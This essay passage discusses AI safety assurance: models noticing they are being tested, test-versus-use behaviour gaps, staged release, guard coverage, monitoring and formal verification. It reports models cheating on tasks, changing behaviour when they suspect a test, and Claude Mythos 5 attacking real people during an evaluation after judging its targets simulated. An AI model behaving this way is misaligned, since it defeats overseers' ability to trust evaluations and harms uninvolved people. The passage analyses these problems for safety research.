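Drawing conclusions from tests also means assuming that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Current models often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

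A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic's investigators looked for such changes with tools that read a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes their finding that awareness of a test seemed to have shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the figure doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse.

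*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compares how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real tasks. All six models did worse in the tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its score substantially, raising it if the explanation was right and lowering it if the explanation was wrong.

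Models can react differently to the same hint. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that tempted models to cheat on a task, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of attempts, but cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result is right, a developer who had learned from Fable 5.1 that such hints hardly matter would have been wrong about Fable 5.2.

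Running more tests doesn't solve this problem. A million tests can measure precisely how a model behaves in tests. But if it behaves differently in use, the estimate of how it behaves there is still wrong, and the developer may not know in which direction. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, expects the effect to become harder to detect because more capable models should be better at hiding their suspicions that they are being tested.

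Believing that a situation is only a test can also make a model dangerous. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model thought nothing was real. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of the test.

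Evidence from real use avoids part of the problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends relying less on tests before release and more on releasing models in stages, with live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue. Staged release resembles bootstrapping, but lacks the strong initial confidence that makes bootstrapping sound. It suits a drug assistant that starts on one ward with a pharmacist checking every answer, but is much less suitable where the first failure could be catastrophic.

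### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Since neither tests nor inspection can establish that a model is highly reliable, Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to pursue the "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". They consider work on reducing hallucinations "welcome and necessary" but insufficient, and they call aligning opaque models intractable. They urge governments to regulate the deployed system, with an assurance case for the whole system, and to require or encourage external monitoring, diversity and fail-safe designs where the risks are high.

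This advice is easiest to follow when a system has a definite purpose. A logistics company can list what might go wrong with its deliveries and decide how often each failure can be tolerated. A general-purpose agent may do tasks as different as writing software and answering letters, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correct results for such agents are hard to specify or check. Without a specification for a guard to enforce, more of the system's safety has to come from the model.

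If a system is allowed to fail dangerously once in a million demands, a better guard reduces how much the engineers have to prove about the model to meet that limit.

| Guard coverage that engineers can justify | Dangerous errors the model may make | Error-free tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
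| No guard | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

A hospital could run and carefully grade 3,000 tests. Most organisations could not do the same for three million, and even then the result would be unreliable if the model detected the tests. A developer of a general-purpose agent is near the bottom of the table, where safety depends most on the model and evidence about the model is hardest to get.

External checks can also depend on the model's own qualities. Developers typically use one AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, but UK AISI warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. A monitor that reads reasoning works only if the reasoning is honest and understandable, which developers have to achieve through training. Some evidence suggests that training can improve behaviour. For example, GPT-6 Astra was better than an older model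 at staying within its permissions. Calling alignment in general "intractable" therefore seems too strong, though such results also come from tests.

In their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both approaches have merit when well executed. The practical disagreement is about how much trust the evidence about a model can justify.

The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal is meant to replace this kind of credit with proof. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, a formal specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the AI's behaviour meets the specification, with a numerical guarantee. For an aircraft that has to stay inside a block of airspace, the world model would describe how it flies, and the specification would define the boundary.

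Bloomfield and Rushby object that these parts cover only three of their eight steps: describing the environment, writing safety requirements, and verification. They accept that the other steps may be implicit, but they want hazard analysis, requirements validation and the overall assurance case made explicit because they consider these the most important and failure-prone parts of the process. They also call the proposal speculative.

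Proof has become much more practical since they wrote that, as Claude's work on open-source libraries shows. But those are ordinary programs, and proving how a large neural network will behave in a hospital is much harder. The objection about the missing steps still applies even if proofs become easy to produce. A verifier given Boeing's original requirements for MCAS could have shown that the software met them, and the software would still have pushed the nose down in response to the faulty sensor.
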